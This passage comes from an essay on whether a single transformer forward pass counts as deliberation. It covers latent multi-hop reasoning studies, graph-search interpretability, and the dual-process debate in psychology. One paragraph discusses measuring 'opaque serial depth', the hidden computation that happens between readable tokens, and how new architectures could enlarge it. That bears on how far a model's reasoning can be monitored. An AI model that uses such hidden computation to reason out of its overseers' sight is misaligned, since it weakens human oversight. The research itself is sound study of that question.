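The theorem implies that, if the conjecture is true, any given transformer will get some rule lists wrong once the lists are long enough. It doesn't specify that length, which could be fifty rules or fifty million. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers may easily solve such problems when the input is small. The negative results also concern exact solutions, though they often extend to approximate ones. A network that finds a good plan for 95 lists out of 100 doesn't contradict the theorem.

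Comparing routes is in TC0 anyway, because threshold circuits can add and compare numbers in constant depth. This holds for any number of routes whose legs the prompt lists. The theorem also gives no reason to treat people and transformers differently, since people deliberate even though no one can follow a million interlocking rules in their head.

### Why a network may have to store a fact twice

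A second limit arises because each layer has its own weights. Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives this example of a two-hop question: which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died? Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. If the network stores Tesla's age in layer 20 and the element in layer 15, the number 86 appears in the residual stream only after layer 15 has run, so the network can't use it to look up radon.

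The model needs another copy of the fact about radon somewhere after layer 20 to answer. A recurrent network needs only one copy because it uses the same weights in every round. Chain of thought also avoids the problem. If the model writes "86", the next pass starts from that number and can use the fact at layer 15. In a single pass, a network that must be able to use any of its facts at any of $k$ hops needs roughly $k$ copies of its knowledge, at different depths.

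In 2024 Eden Biran and colleagues tested this by copying the vector from a later layer into an earlier one and letting the pass run on from there, so that the network could use its earlier weights again. In up to 66% of the two-hop questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. This count is generous, because one success among many choices of layer was enough, but the result suggests that the later layers sometimes lacked a fact that the earlier ones had.

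A right answer doesn't prove that a network made both hops. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because she is American, without working out her birth year. So they left out questions where the name and the answer might have appeared together in the training text.

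Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, closed the loophole completely by fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on made-up facts and asking questions that combined them. The models failed when both facts were made up, but could succeed when one was ordinary knowledge. This fits the idea of duplicate copies, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation. A familiar fact that appeared in many contexts during training may be stored at several depths, while fine-tuning may have put the new one at a single depth.

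Greenblatt's own measurements from the start of 2026 show that the limit has moved. He built a new set of questions from facts models already know and required the models to answer immediately.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Accuracy falls with each hop, but without a sharp cutoff. If every extra hop had the same independent chance of success, the two-hop scores would predict 36% and 10% for three hops, which is close to the measured scores. Claude Opus 4 also did better than the newer Opus 4.5, so newer releases aren't always better at this. The models all date from 2025. The questions use real facts, which makes shortcuts harder to rule out than if the facts were invented.

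The route question depends less on duplicate facts, because its numbers are in the prompt and an attention head in any layer can fetch them. But the network still needs duplicate operations. If it adds in layer 20 and must add again to the result, it needs a second adder in a later layer. The running totals that appeared in the J-space in successive layers also suggest this.

### Climbing from the goal

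The network that Brinkmann and colleagues trained shows this duplication in detail. Each problem is a randomly generated tree with 16 points. The prompt lists the tree's connections in shuffled order and gives the root as the starting point and the end of one branch as the goal. The network must output the path between them. It has one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters, and it found the exact path for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

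The network works backwards. In the first layer, the head copies each parent's name to the position of its child, so one vector contains both names. In each later layer, a head looks up the parent of the point the network has reached and writes that parent at the last position. Each of these layers climbs one level, so a network with $L$ layers can climb $L - 1$ levels, or five here. The network had to learn the same lookup separately in each of the five layers.

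To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of a layer's head with its output on a different tree. They chose the second tree so that both trees had the same node at the level that layer should have reached. If the account is right, the swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

The network handles many longer paths by working in parallel. It starts further climbs at other positions, mostly on tokens such as commas that carry no useful information, and then joins the pieces at the last position. If one piece runs from the goal up to B and another from B up to A, joining them moves the network several levels at once. Disturbing these stored pieces had no effect on paths of up to four steps and a large effect on paths longer than five. When neither method is enough, the last two layers use a rule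 of thumb that favours children of the current point that aren't dead ends.

The network takes several serial steps here without considering alternatives. Each node in a tree has at most one parent, so climbing from the goal never requires a choice between branches. The network can find the right branch without representing where the other one leads. Its score is therefore good evidence of serial depth but weak evidence for the mark of representing hypothetical alternatives.

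### Spreading out from every point

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) used graphs in which points can have several parents, and asked for the next point on a path to the goal. Their networks also had six layers with one head each, but every token could attend to every other, unlike in a language model.

They found that a trained network stores, at each point, the set of points reachable from there. Suppose the set at point 1 includes 3, and the set at 3 includes 5. The next layer can merge them, so the set at 1 includes 5. A merge can double the distance covered, so $l$ merges could reach up to $2^l$ steps. Four merges would be enough for a goal 12 steps away, while a network that advanced one step per layer would need about 12 layers. The number of serial steps a problem needs therefore depends on the method as well as the problem, which weakens the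 premise that deliberation takes a definite number of them.

This method is closer to deliberation than climbing is. The network computes where every option leads, including the ones it doesn't take, and can then choose the neighbour whose set contains the goal. As in the Sokoban network, though, the sets only separate options that work from options that don't.

The number of layers did not cause the search failures in Saparov and colleagues' transformers. Networks trained on random graphs, where the goal is usually one or two steps away, failed on longer searches, while those trained on graphs that made all distances equally common and removed useful shortcuts were nearly perfect. A network trained on distances up to 12 managed 13 and 14 but nothing longer. For 8-layer networks, the chance that training succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew, and making the networks bigger didn't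 help. Letting them search step by step in text didn't solve the problem either, although each step needed only three or four layers. Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training won't teach transformers to search, but they allow that much larger models might differ.

### Branches of equal length

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, asked how deep a search a model can learn when nobody shows it easier versions first. Their problems are stars, with a centre and 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 branches of equal length. The prompt lists the connections in random order with random labels and names the end of one branch as the goal. The model must output the first point on that branch at once. Since all the branches look alike from the centre, a model that can't trace the connections can only guess, and will be right $1/k$ of the time with $k$ branches. To compare different values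 of $k$, they rescaled the accuracy:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. Xu and colleagues counted a model as able to plan at a given branch length if it clearly beat guessing for at least one number of branches. They trained each model on only one branch length at a time.

| Model | Preparation | Longest branch |
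|---|---|---|
| 8-layer network with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion, and Qwen 3, 8 billion | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion, and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Large models easily handled stars with ten branches, which the small network could not solve, but they could handle only slightly deeper ones. Models that could solve larger, shallower stars failed on one with only 13 points but branches six points long. The GPT results are less certain than the others because each rests on 100 test problems. GPT-5.4 might have a higher limit after fine-tuning, which OpenAI doesn't let outsiders do.

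Attention patterns suggest that the small network also worked backwards. On stars with three or more branches that it could solve, it paid far more attention to the connections between the goal and the centre than if it had spread its attention evenly. On stars it couldn't solve, its attention was close to even. The larger models' mistakes also suggest this. When Xu and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B on branches longer than those it had trained on, 95% of its errors were points on the correct branch, but too far from the centre. The model had apparently traced the path back from the goal and run out of steps before it finished.

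Several results suggest that the number of layers was not the limit. The small network failed on branches of length four whether it had 8, 16 or 32 layers. Models that had learned to solve branches of length five could handle up to eight at test time, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. Models trained to write out the steps solved branches of length twenty after only 20 training updates. When Xu and colleagues gradually removed the written steps during training, the small network learned to search branches of length six in one pass, at least with two branches. That was twice the depth it had learned to search by itself.

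Their explanation is that training on the final answer rewards nothing until every step works. A network first learns to guess any neighbour of the centre, then either jumps to near-perfect accuracy or starts memorising the training problems. This also explains why Saparov and colleagues got so much further, since training on a mixture of distances let their networks learn short searches and extend them.

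### The same layers, trained differently

Language models usually learn by predicting the next token. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared this with training a network to predict several upcoming tokens at once through extra outputs. They ignored the extra outputs after training, so both kinds of network produced one token per pass in the same way.

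On star graphs with two paths of five points each, counting the centre, networks trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, however much data they had. Networks that also predicted the token after that reached 100% with half a million examples. Xu and colleagues would count these branches as length four, a length at which their small network also failed.

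One reason is that ordinary training allows a shortcut. The network is given the correct path so far, and on a star every point after the first has only one way forward. It therefore only has to follow the last connection, and it gets little practice at the one choice that requires planning. To remove the shortcut, Huang and colleagues used binary trees, which fork at every step. Training on several tokens still did better in most settings, so the shortcut is only part of the explanation.

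They then worked out the mathematics for a simplified two-layer network on paths of three points. The extra output reads directly from the first layer and has to predict the goal, which gives that layer its own learning signal and teaches it to attend to the goal. The second layer can then learn to find the point that leads there. With next-token training, the signals for the two layers are mixed, and neither learns its part. Xu and colleagues left three-point paths out of their study because such short paths need no looking ahead, but Huang and colleagues found the same backward pattern of attention in an ordinary 8-layer network on larger stars.

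The advantage depends on the task. On a puzzle that asks for true or false values satisfying a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% to 87% when the network trained on seven tokens at once. On Countdown, where players combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

A trained model's failure on a deep search is weak evidence about what its layers could do. The longest searches in these studies also don't prove that a pass compares options, because tracing a path back from the goal is a chain of lookups.

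### Passes that could continue

A standard transformer can't continue a pass beyond its last layer, which is a limitation when one token needs more computation than others. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small Sudoku in which the first blank could be a 1 or a 3. A later blank can only be a 3, so the first must be a 1. A model that fills in the blanks in order must commit to the first one after the same amount of computation as any other token.

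Researchers changed the transformer's design so that, at chosen points, it feeds its final vectors back in as new input for several rounds before it outputs a token. Accuracy on full-sized Sudoku rose from 12.5% to 35.5%. Adding blank tokens to the prompt instead, which gives the network more room but no extra rounds, left accuracy at 12.5%. The researchers also trained the extra rounds to predict later tokens, so the gain may come partly from that training. They fixed the number of rounds in advance, so the network does more computation before answering but doesn't determine how much.

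Other designs would allow much deeper computation than a standard transformer, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. In a network with recurrent layers, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, depth can grow in proportion to the length, because each token's computation can depend on the result for the previous token. If a model's chain of thought consisted of vectors instead of words, every round of thinking would add to the depth.

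The fixed-depth argument still appears to apply to current models. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) measured the longest computation between one readable token and the next in open-weight models. They found that it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly over recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They warn that a "full-bandwidth" transformer, which can pass its internal state from token to token through a whole text, would greatly increase the depth. The fixed-depth argument wouldn't apply to such a model, since its hidden computation could go on for as long as the text does.

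## Whether the distinction is binary or a matter of degree

A network with 60 layers can take more serial steps than one with six, and there is no particular number of layers at which those steps begin to count as deliberation. If deliberation were just a long enough chain of steps, it would come in degrees, as tallness does. Psychologists have argued for at least 30 years over whether human intuition and deliberation differ in degree or are separate kinds of process.

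### Two kinds of process

The evidence for two kinds of processing starts with conflicts between logic and belief. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) describes experiments in which people judged whether believable and unbelievable conclusions followed from two premises. The table gives the share of arguments they accepted as valid.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
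|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Logic and belief both affect the answers, but Evans and Stanovich concede that this doesn't require two processes. They put more weight on the finding that logical accuracy falls and the influence of belief grows when people have to hurry or remember something else at the same time. If these burdens only made the task harder, people would guess more and both influences should weaken. Evans and Stanovich conclude that the burdens suppress a process that needs working memory and leave another running.

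Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 thinking only by working memory and decoupling, so they can treat slowness, conscious awareness and step-by-step order as correlates that often accompany it but need not. This lets them accept a good deal of gradual variation, all of it within Type 2 thinking. Someone can apply a rule carefully, casually or anywhere in between, and people differ continuously in how well they can sustain a supposition.

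Dual-process theories separate one kind of processing, Type 2, from a mixed collection of others, Type 1. Stanovich calls the sources of Type 1 processing "the autonomous set of systems", which includes habits and specialised modules. He also divides Type 2 processing into two levels. The lower level keeps suppositions apart from beliefs, and the higher one determines when to override an intuitive response, much as Sloman's meta-management does. Together with Type 1, this gives his theory three levels of control.

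Shea's two styles of computation form a different binary, in which a step either works whatever its inputs represent or it doesn't. Real networks can mix the two. The attention heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B record a word's role but keep some information about the word itself. A network might also add any two numbers below 60 correctly but fail with larger ones. Whether its procedure is general with a limited range or a large collection of special cases depends on how it does the sum.

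### One scale

Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberative judgments both follow rules, so psychology needs one account of them. On their view, the experiments with believable conclusions show two rules in conflict. Evans and Stanovich reply that any process a computer can model follows rules in some sense, which leaves open whether the mechanisms are the same. They are right, since a thermostat and a chess program both follow rules but work very differently.

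The psychologist Magda Osman has a better argument for a single scale, based on difficulty. Trafford and Tillas, in *Intuition & Reason*, present it with data from experiments by Wim De Neys, in which people judged arguments while remembering a pattern of dots. When logic and belief agreed, accuracy stayed close to perfect however hard the pattern was to remember. When they conflicted, accuracy fell as the pattern got harder. A dual-process theorist would say that people used a different process for the conflicting arguments. Osman says that they used the same process throughout and that the conflicting arguments were harder.

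A second set of data is harder for dual-process theorists to explain. People had to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. In one version, the rule was a familiar regulation, such as a minimum age for drinking beer, which theorists had assumed people would handle with Type 1 processing. Remembering the dots should then have made no difference, but it lowered accuracy on this version as well as on the abstract one. Trafford and Tillas add that people took about 22 seconds over the familiar rules and 20 over the abstract ones. The times are weak evidence because speed doesn't define either type, so the drop in accuracy matters more. Evans and Stanovich could say that people used Type 2 thinking for the familiar rules, but then theorists can't predict which type people will use for a task.

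A single scale of difficulty works badly for transformers. The fine-tuned models that Xu and colleagues tested could find paths through star graphs with ten branches, but failed on a smaller star with longer branches. A long list of routes tests the labels that bind each time to its route, while a chain of connecting trains tests whether the model has enough layers. A model could improve at one of these problems without improving at the other.

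### Features that vary separately

In 2018 David Melnikoff and John Bargh attacked the idea of two types in a paper called *The mythical number two*. They considered four features that psychologists often attribute to Type 1 processes: being unconscious, unintentional, uncontrollable and efficient, meaning that the process uses little mental capacity. Type 2 processes supposedly have the opposite four. Melnikoff and Bargh objected that nobody had shown that these features go together, and gave cases where they don't. A forum post, *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, collects several of them:

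- A skilled typist doesn't consciously monitor each keystroke, but never starts typing without intending to. Typing is unconscious and intentional.
- A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents, although the answer is 5. Nobody has found a way to make people think of a different wrong answer first, so the response is uncontrollable. It is also intentional, because it occurs only to someone who is trying to solve the problem.
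- People can learn some tasks slowly, without being able to state the rule they are following, when a spoken rule would have taught them quickly. The learning is unconscious and inefficient.

Four features with two values each allow 16 combinations, but the typology covers only two of them. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer had earlier made the same objection using six features, which allow 64 combinations.

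Gordon Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Valerie Thompson answered that the critique attacked a view they had already rejected. They wrote that a dual-process theory could rest on a single dichotomy, and that the other features need not line up with it. Melnikoff and Bargh replied in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that a theory has to make predictions, and that nobody can derive any from a feature that correlates with nothing else. They also quoted the defenders' papers, which still described Type 1 processes as fast and Type 2 as slow. Melnikoff and Bargh (2023) later wrote that the two systems "do not exist".

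The reply succeeds against a theory with only one defining feature, but it is weaker against the 2013 version, which has two (working memory and decoupling). Because these are different things, the claim that they go together is a prediction, which an experimenter can test by loading someone's working memory and checking whether they can still reason from a supposition. The quotations show that the defenders write loosely, but that doesn't make their theory false.

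### Whether the dispute matters

De Neys had co-written the defenders' reply, but three years later he argued in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021) that psychologists should drop the question. He found no good evidence that could decide between one process and two, and he thought an answer wouldn't help explain the mechanisms of thinking.

In *Commentary on De Neys (2021)*, the philosopher Aliya Dewey explains why evidence can't settle whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. Suppose they lie at opposite ends of a scale of attentional control. Some defenders of two kinds say that a large enough difference in quantity amounts to a difference in kind, but no amount of data can establish how large is large enough. Any line dividing the scale into two types would therefore be arbitrary.

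Dewey proposes basing the distinction on an event instead of an amount. When people notice a conflict between possible answers, they bring in extra mental resources, a process psychologists call analytic engagement. If this happens all at once, as when a signal crosses a threshold, it separates the processes before it from those after it, without anyone having to choose where to draw the line. The processes on the two sides would also have to run interestingly different algorithms, for example rules of thumb that take little effort before the event and calculations that take much more after it. The proposal fails if engagement is gradual or if the algorithms hardly differ. Dewey admits that it's unclear how to test this and suspects that it will take brain measurements. De Neys published a reply warning of "the perils of reframing" the debate.

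Analytic engagement has no obvious counterpart inside a forward pass, since every layer runs whether the problem needs it or not. The closest equivalent is a model starting to write out its reasoning, which happens between passes. Using Dewey's event as the boundary for machines would therefore class every forward pass as intuitive. That seems hasty, because the chess program with a fixed search depth never brings in extra resources either, yet it runs a computationally intensive algorithm on every move.

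De Neys's charge that the answer would be useless could fairly be made against the word "deliberative" too, because each mark makes predictions without it. For example, binding predicts that exchanging two labels will exchange the answers. The word adds something only if finding some of the marks in a system makes the others more likely. Dewey refers here to the philosopher Richard Boyd's idea that some natural kinds are groups of properties that an underlying mechanism keeps together. In measles, for instance, fever, cough and rash go together because one virus causes them, and a patient without the rash can still have the disease. A few counterexamples therefore don't refute such a kind, although they would if nothing held its properties together.

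### A space of designs

Sloman points out that people readily call a sleepwalker unconscious because she is asleep. They also say that anyone who sees a door handle is conscious, and a sleepwalker who opens a shut door must have seen the handle. Sloman uses this case to show that "conscious" is a cluster concept rather than a single notion, and that people disagree about how to apply it when only some of the features in the cluster are present.

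More facts about sleepwalkers wouldn't settle the disagreement. People can make a cluster concept precise in different ways for different purposes, and Sloman calls it pointless to ask which of the resulting definitions is correct. He compares this to chemistry, where atomic theory kept centuries-old words such as "iron" and "carbon" and added new ones, such as "isotope", that nobody could have defined earlier. He expects a theory of architectures to generate better concepts of mind in the same way. In the meantime, he would replace the single question about consciousness with many questions about what different designs can do. The four marks similarly replace the single question of whether a system is deliberative with four narrower ones.

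Sloman also suggests that researchers look for "major design discontinuities" in evolution and compare the designs before and after each one. The comparison need not produce a number or rank all designs in one order. Sloman likens a good comparison to a useful consumer report, which describes what each product does well and badly. His approach therefore needs neither a single scale, which requires one ranking, nor a binary, which requires one discontinuity to matter more than the rest.

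The ability to suppose something is a plausible discontinuity. The forum post on working memory gives the example of someone who sees an apple in a tree and imagines knocking it down with a stone. A creature with only one representation of the apple couldn't imagine this without coming to believe that the apple had fallen. A second, separate copy lets it try out the stone in its head, and little else has to change. The same post argues that Type 2 thinking in general consists of automatic steps linked through working memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 may get 10 × 24 = 240 almost without effort, but must hold the 240 while working out 7 × 24 = 168 and then add the two to get 408. Working memory makes the long calculation possible, and the calculation can then be extended one step at a time.

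Some boundaries are less sharp than they seem. Sloman's group built software in which rules read from several memories and write to others. A set of such rules has some features of a neural network, which blurs the line between symbolic and neural systems.

### Vague cases and matters of degree

Being a matter of degree is different from having unclear cases, and a distinction can have either feature without the other, although people often confuse the two. Height is a matter of degree, but "taller than 180 centimetres" has a sharp boundary. A hot dog is an unclear case of a sandwich because it shares some features with typical sandwiches and lacks others, not because it has only part of some quantity that sandwiches have in full. "Tall" is a matter of degree and also has unclear cases.

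If "deliberative" comes in degrees, like "tall", a transformer's forward pass might be a little deliberative, and a larger model's pass a little more so. If it is a category like "sandwich", which doesn't come in degrees, an unclear verdict means only that the pass has some of the features of deliberation. We could then say which features it has, but not how deliberative it is.

Each mark also varies by degree in its own ways. A system can represent two alternatives or twenty, and its labels can be sharp or blurred. Adding up these different quantities would require deciding how much an extra alternative counts relative to a sharper label.

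### Six systems compared

The table scores six systems on the four marks and on control over stopping.

| System | Represents alternatives | Compares and selects | Binds values | Reusable workspace | Control over stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No |
| Winner-take-all network | No | Selects only | No | No | Partly |
| Rat acting from habit | No | Selects only | No | Not used | No |
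| Animal that plans | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| One transformer pass | Partly | Weak evidence | Yes | Partly | No |
| Person weighing a decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The thermostat has no options to compare. The winner-take-all network gets "partly" for stopping because, if its rival responses inhibit each other over time, it takes longer to settle when they are nearly equal, though nothing in it monitors this. The rat has a working memory, but its habit of pressing the lever doesn't use it, so the score is for the habit and not the whole animal. The planning animal is one that passes the devaluation test, choosing between levers by what they now deliver. Sloman conjectures that many animals deliberate without meta-management, so it is unclear whether the planning animal controls when it stops.

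The scores for the transformer need more explanation:

- Represents alternatives, partly. Some language models prepare a word several tokens before they write it, and Cruz's chess network carried information about where each of two good lines led. Sceptics doubt that networks construct these representations instead of recalling familiar patterns.
- Compares and selects, weak evidence. The chess network comes closest, but it is still open whether a language model scores options by their outcomes within one pass.
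- Binds values, yes. Exchanging labels exchanges the answers. The remaining disagreement is about how far this reaches, because labels that record position blur in long lists.
- Reusable workspace, partly. The J-space has many readers and changing contents, but Dehaene and Naccache object to the lack of loops, and the broadcast test failed for number words.
- Control over stopping, no. The last layer always comes at the same place. Few would dispute this for a standard transformer, though they might dispute whether it matters.

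### Whether the marks come apart

Five features scored yes or no allow 32 profiles. If deliberative systems had all five and reactive systems had none, only two profiles would occur. If the features formed a single scale, always appearing in the same order, there would be six, from none to all five. If the features varied freely, all 32 could occur.

The transformer's row in the table doesn't fit a strict two-way split, because a forward pass binds values but can't control when it stops. However, no leading defender of two kinds of processing holds the strict view. Evans and Stanovich would test only for working memory and decoupling, and the table leaves open whether a forward pass has either.

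The best argument against a single scale is the comparison between the transformer and the planning animal. A mouse that presses less for a food it has just filled up on is acting on the value of an outcome, which nobody has clearly shown a language model doing in one pass. The transformer can link any name to any number on the spot, and the mice gave no sign of that ability. If both differences are real, neither system is more deliberative than the other overall. But the mice weren't tested on new pairings, and the drinks-machine prompt might show that a pass can compare outcomes, so an experiment could still rank the two systems.

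Studies of individual networks also provide evidence. The networks that Li and Webb trained on tokens with fixed roles scored almost perfectly on familiar arrangements without general binding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still find the odd one out after researchers removed most of its J-space, so it can make one kind of comparison without that workspace.

The marks are not fully independent, though. A system can't compare the outcomes of its options without representing those outcomes, which rules out the 8 of 32 profiles that have the second mark but not the first. The comparison also requires some kind of store, even if a store with few readers would do. The view that deliberation has several dimensions is therefore right that the marks can occur separately, but some of them depend on others.

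### Small changes that bring new capacities

The two-way view would be more plausible if a small change in mechanism produced a large change in what a system can do. Unrestricted binding is the obvious candidate for such a change. A network that attaches labels can handle cases it has never encountered, unlike a network with one unit for each pair of a route and a time, which is limited to a finite list.

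Training can produce this change quite suddenly. Li and Webb's networks had almost no general binding when trained on a small vocabulary and almost complete general binding when trained on one five times as large. Wu and colleagues' small transformer relied on a shortcut for a long time before it learned to follow assignments properly.

These results don't show that binding is all or nothing, because general binding might improve smoothly as the vocabulary grows fivefold. In Li and Webb's task with people and attributes, restricting the roles left the flip rate, their measure of general binding, at 44%. That average is consistent with networks that bind properly on some prompts and not at all on others, and also with a half-formed mechanism that tips the answer only when other signals are weak. A general method also has practical limits, such as position labels that blur in long lists. Moving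 from a list to a method is a difference in kind, but the number of items the method can handle is a matter of degree.

Other thresholds bring no new capacity, such as those in a thermostat or in the layer where the activation for a mixture of two countries settles on one of them. Extra structure may also bring only a better score. Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, built a network of 635 parameters with separate "intuition" and "deliberation" pathways and trained it to predict how people answer 64 syllogisms. Both pathways did the same task, but the deliberation pathway, which combines five small internal states through a learned gate, did it better. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with people's answers, against 0.73 for the intuition pathway. An ordinary network with 2,505 parameters reached 0.71, although with so few comparisons the gap between it and the deliberation pathway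 could be chance. Anthony uses the two names as labels for parts of the design and doesn't claim that the network searches through alternatives.
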